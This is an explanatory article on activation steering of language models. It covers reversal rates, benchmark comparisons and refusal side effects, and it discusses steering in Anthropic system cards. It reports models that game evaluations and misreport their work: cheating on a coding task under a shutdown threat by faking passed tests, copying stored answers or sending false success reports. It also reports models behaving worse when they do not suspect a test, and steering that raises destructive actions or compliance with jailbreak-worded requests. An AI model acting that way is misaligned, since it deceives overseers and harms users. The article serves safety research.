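| Layer | Average slope | Middle 95% of random slopes | Inputs with negative slopes | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | +1.2 | −0.3 to +0.3 | 15% | Fluent |
| 20 | +0.1 | −0.3 to +0.3 | 48% | Fluent |
| 28 | −0.6 | −0.4 to +0.4 | 80% | Fluent |

Layer 13 is the obvious choice, although steering there still shifts the output the wrong way on 15% of inputs. With 100 test inputs, the true share could plausibly be between 9% and 23%. If most of the inputs with a reversed effect share a format, such as "No" as the matching answer, computing the vector from better-balanced examples may help. A larger α would strengthen the unwanted effect on those inputs.

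At layer 20, the slopes for individual inputs matter more than the average slope. If they are all close to zero, stronger steering or a different vector might work. If they form two clusters, one on each side of zero, changing the vector's sign would only swap the inputs that benefit with those that don't.

Steering at layer 28 may reverse the intended effect, but in a sweep of 32 layers, one or two would fall outside the random range by chance, so the result needs confirmation on new questions. If it is confirmed, subtracting the vector at layer 28 may correct the average effect, but steering at layer 13 is simpler. Swapping the vectors between the two layers, and repeating the layer 28 edit with the later layers and the final rescaling frozen, would help find the cause.

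## How far can steering be relied on to control a model?

In the invented sweep above, the vector at layer 13 raised the average score but lowered it for 15% of inputs. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the vector is for.

### What a reversal costs

Researchers often steer a model to find out whether it uses a representation. A reversal does little to undermine this test. If adding a direction reliably lowers a behaviour, and random directions that disturb the model equally don't, then the direction influences the behaviour, even if researchers expected an increase. They may still explain the effect wrongly, for example by concluding that a head promotes refusal when it suppresses it. A null result is weaker evidence, because a model may use a concept without responding to one particular vector for it.

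Someone who wants a chatbot to write shorter or more cheerful answers needs steering to work well on average and have tolerable side effects. If a vector meant to shorten answers lengthens 15% of them, most users are still better off. If the vector's overall effect is reversed, the problem will be visible in the average answer length, and switching the vector off will fix it.

A safety edit may have to work on every input. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of its tasks, and an edit lowers this to 2% on 90% of them but raises it to 50% on the rest. The overall rate falls to 6.8%, but a user who works only on the remaining tasks now has a model that cheats half the time, and anyone who wants it to misbehave will look for those tasks. The developer may also have relaxed other safeguards because the average improved.

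Testing can't cheaply rule this out. If *n* independent test inputs show no reversal, the 95% upper limit on the true share *p* of reversed inputs is given by

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a test of 300 inputs finds no reversals, the true reversal rate could still be as high as 1%, or 10,000 in a million requests. That limit holds only for requests similar to the tested ones. A test with no reversals may also be hard to get, since Tan and colleagues found anti-steerable inputs in all 40 of their datasets.

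### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

A developer can also just ask for a behaviour in the prompt, or fine-tune the model. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared these options in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each method had to work 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to ordinary instructions. A judge model rated the answers from 0 to 2 for the concept (*c*), for following the instruction (*i*) and for fluency (*f*), and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

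$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a fluent answer about the bridge that ignores the question earns nothing.

Prompting averaged 0.894, fine-tuning methods 0.615 to 0.741, and the best steering method, a trained vector, 0.543. Steering with the mean difference scored 0.239, and steering with a linear probe's direction scored 0.098, although the two detected the concepts about equally well (both had an AUC of 0.94).

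The mean difference also did worse at the later of the two layers tested in each model. Its score fell from 0.297 at layer 10 to 0.178 at layer 20 in the smaller model, and from 0.322 at layer 20 to 0.158 at layer 31 in the larger one. Each layer had its own list of concepts, but prompting scored about the same on both lists, so the later layer's concepts don't seem to have been harder.

Better training has since narrowed the gap between steering and prompting. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained each vector so that adding it would make an answer with the concept more likely than an ordinary answer, and removing the activation's component along it would make the ordinary answer more likely. These vectors still trailed prompting in larger models, scoring 1.269 in Gemma 3 27B against 1.547 for prompting.

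Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that a prompt changes activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector pushes equally hard everywhere. They therefore let the activation set the strength at each token:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w^{\top}h + b)\,z$$

Here *z* is the steering direction, and *w* and *b* are learned. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the edit does not steer tokens with a negative value. The strongest version on the benchmark applies such an edit at every layer. These edits are first trained to reproduce a prompted model's activations when the prompt is absent.

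Scores on the layer 20 concept lists show the progress:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Mean difference | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Best steering method in the original comparison | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Vector trained with two goals | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Token-specific steering at every layer | 0.871 | 1.120 |

Only methods much more elaborate than adding a mean difference have closed the gap on this benchmark. In the smaller model, the token-specific method's answers were also noticeably less relevant to the instruction. These scores are averages, so they don't show on how many inputs steering pushes the model the wrong way.

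Gemma 2 9B followed 85.7% of formatting instructions when prompted, compared with 71.9% under the best steering method, but steering did slightly better than prompting in two of the three other models. Some instructions include a number, such as how many sections to write, which a single fixed direction can't convey. Adding token-specific steering at one layer to the prompt raised the success rate in all four models, from 62–86% to 83–93%, but lowered coherence by up to six points out of 100.

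Steering has a clearer advantage over prompting when users try to override a model's instructions. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested this with 20 rules about what the model should avoid. In Gemma 3 27B, the trained steering vector scored 0.734 out of 2, while the better of two prompting methods scored 0.275. A user's message can contradict a prompt but can't remove an edit to the activations. When users didn't try to override the instructions, prompting was better at suppressing concepts too.

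### Side effects on refusal

A vector can work as intended and still make a model less safe. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six chat models towards traits and attitudes chosen without regard to refusal, then gave them harmful requests. Some vectors made the models more likely to comply, and others less likely. The changes were mostly modest for plain requests and larger for requests worded to get around refusals.

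The effect seems related to a vector's overlap with the model's refusal direction. In the test with the clearest effects, this overlap explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models. But removing the overlapping part reduced the average change in those models by only 15% to 25%. The reduction would probably be larger if the overlap were the main cause. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves several directions, or that later layers rebuild the part they removed. Sampling noise may account for some of the remainder, because with 100 requests per condition, the compliance rate can easily change by a few points.

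Checking the overlap takes very little compute and can reveal a problem, but removing the overlap doesn't make a vector safe. A developer also needs to test harmful and harmless requests separately, because a vector that makes the model refuse more harmful requests can make it refuse more harmless ones too.

### How long a built-in edit lasts

Developers can build a steering direction into a model's weights, but later fine-tuning may weaken its effect. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested this with an edit for shorter answers in five models. For each matrix *W* that writes to the residual stream, they used

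$$W' = W + a\,d\,d^{\top}W$$

where *d* is the brevity direction, scaled to length 1. This multiplies whatever the matrix writes along *d* by 1 + *a*. Unlike ordinary steering, it changes the weights and can only amplify a signal that is already there.

They then fine-tuned the models on general example answers for 1,024 steps. The table gives average answer lengths in tokens, and the last column is the share of the original shortening that remained:

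| Model | Before the edit | After the edit | After fine-tuning | Effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82 | 53 | 53 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 170 | 85 | 70 | 118% |
| Llama 3 8B | 130 | 76 | 64 | 122% |
| Qwen3 14B | 31 | 17 | 27 | 29% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 127 | 72 | 128 | −3% |

The mean of 73% doesn't describe any of the five models well. The edit kept its full effect in three of them and lost all of it in SOLAR. Qwen's answers were so short to begin with that a change of ten tokens counts as a large loss. Fine-tuning may itself have changed answer lengths, which could explain the values above 100%.

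The edit kept all of its effect on average after about 420 steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that a model of human preferences rates highly. Answers were 59 tokens long with the edit, compared with 96 after the same training without it. The two kinds of training used different data, so this doesn't show that reinforcement learning generally weakens edits less.

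Fine-tuning reversed less than 1% of the edit in every run, even when answer length returned to its starting point, so inspecting the weights would not have revealed the losses. Glass and colleagues therefore recommend testing the behaviour again after further training.

### Steering in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic has used steering to check the safety tests it runs on its Claude models, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. The 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* was the company's first system card to use mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. According to Hua, in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the researchers steered the model against representations of being evaluated, using directions from sparse autoencoder features and from pairs of prompts that called a scenario real or fictional. The model then mentioned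 being tested less often, but it sometimes gave more misaligned answers.

The model may behave worse when it doesn't suspect a test, which would make ordinary test results too optimistic. Fewer mentions of testing are some evidence that the edit worked as intended. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 notes that models don't always say so when they suspect a test, so the edit may partly have stopped the model from mentioning its suspicions.

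The results of Li and colleagues suggest another interpretation. If the evaluation direction overlaps with the refusal direction, suppressing the evaluation direction could make the model more compliant whether or not it suspects a test. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that such suppression in a 2026 model especially increased cooperation with misuse, as would be expected from this overlap. Researchers could help decide between the interpretations by measuring the overlap and comparing the edit with random directions that disturb the model equally. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says that evaluation awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

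Steering can also have the opposite of the effect that a vector's name suggests. In *Section 4b*, notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, hugobowne reports that vectors for feeling peaceful or relaxed increased destructive actions, while vectors for frustration and paranoia reduced them. A developer who added a calming vector for safety would therefore have made this model more dangerous. The proposed explanation is that positive emotions made the model deliberate less. Without steering, activations for positive emotion were also stronger just before destructive actions. This is a valuable check because it doesn't depend on the model responding normally to steering.

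Steering strength may also matter. *Split Personality*, by bigsnarfdude, describes a finding from the card that features linked to transgressive actions encouraged those actions at low activation and inhibited them at high activation.

Anthropic also planned to use steering in a released product. According to a discussion thread about the *System Card* that quotes the original card for Fable 5, steering vectors were one of several ways to make the model less effective at frontier AI development. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Its reason, quoted in Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), was that recent models can speed up their own development. According to Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, users would not have been told, and after strong criticism Anthropic replaced the plan within 48 hours with a visible switch to an older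 model.

This would have been an easy use of steering, because an edit that only damaged the model's work would also have achieved the goal. But users whose requests triggered the safeguard by mistake would have received worse answers without knowing why.

### An experiment on cheating

A 2026 forum post, *Emotion steering moves cheat*, used emotion vectors to change how often Gemma 2 2B cheated on a coding task. The prompt said that the model had failed seven times and faced shutdown if it failed again. It could solve the problem honestly or use a forbidden shortcut. The vector combined calm and confidence, and each percentage comes from about 50 answers:

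| Available shortcut | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake a passed test with a setting | 4% | 26% | 44% |
| Copy a stored answer | 0% | 46% | 8% |
| Send a false success report | not tested | 56% | 43% |

The first row looks like ordinary steering, but in the second, adding and subtracting the vector both greatly reduced cheating. A developer who had tested only the first scenario would have expected adding the vector to increase cheating in the second.

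The samples were small, and the rise from 26% to 44% could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 36 percentage points. The fall to 4% is less likely to be due to chance. The two judge models also agreed only moderately on what counted as cheating. In a later part of the study, the unsteered rate in the first scenario was 80% according to one judge and 33% according to the other, so the absolute rates mean little. LessWrong had automatically rejected the post under its ban on writing produced with language models.

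The post also describes training probes to predict cheating from the activations and subtracting their directions while the model answered. Across three conditions with 30 to 50 answers each, subtracting the main probe's direction changed the cheating rate by an average of 0 points according to one judge and −9 points according to the other. Nearly all of the −9 came from one condition. The experiment could have missed an effect of about 20 points in a single condition.

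The post concludes that adding a vector works and suppressing a probe's direction doesn't. But subtraction can work in this model, because subtracting another vector, made from stories about authorised and unauthorised actions, lowered cheating by 5 to 45 points in seven of nine comparisons. The probe directions came from a different method and were applied at a different layer, and either difference could explain why they failed. Their failure fits the earlier evidence that good detectors are often poor steering vectors.

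### A control method or a research instrument?

The best case for steering as a control method is that it can be useful without being perfect. Prompts and fine-tuning fail too, and few studies measure how often a prompt backfires on individual inputs, so steering may look less reliable partly because researchers have examined it more closely. A steering vector takes little computation to make, is easy to adjust or switch off, and is hard for a user to override. It can also improve on a good prompt. If a developer fixes the model, layer and strength and tests both signs of the vector on realistic inputs, the average effect can be stable. In Raj's study, for example, the average gain was almost the same on new questions.

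The argument for using steering mainly as a research tool is that each of those tests covers so little. In the studies above, the effect of steering changed with the type of task, the steering strength or further training, and a seemingly unrelated vector altered refusal, so any change to the system can require new tests. Developers may have too few realistic examples of rare and dangerous behaviour to run these tests. If they have enough, they can often use the same examples to improve a prompt or fine-tune the model. In research, however, an effect opposite to the one expected is informative, as with the calming vectors that increased destructive actions.

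The first argument seems right for common behaviours that are easy to measure and whose mistakes do little harm, such as the length or tone of an answer. The second is more convincing where a reversal on a single input could do serious harm. Steering might still reduce the number of failures in those cases, but another safeguard has to catch the rest. For example, a developer who steers a coding model away from cheating should still run the final tests on a system that the model can't alter.
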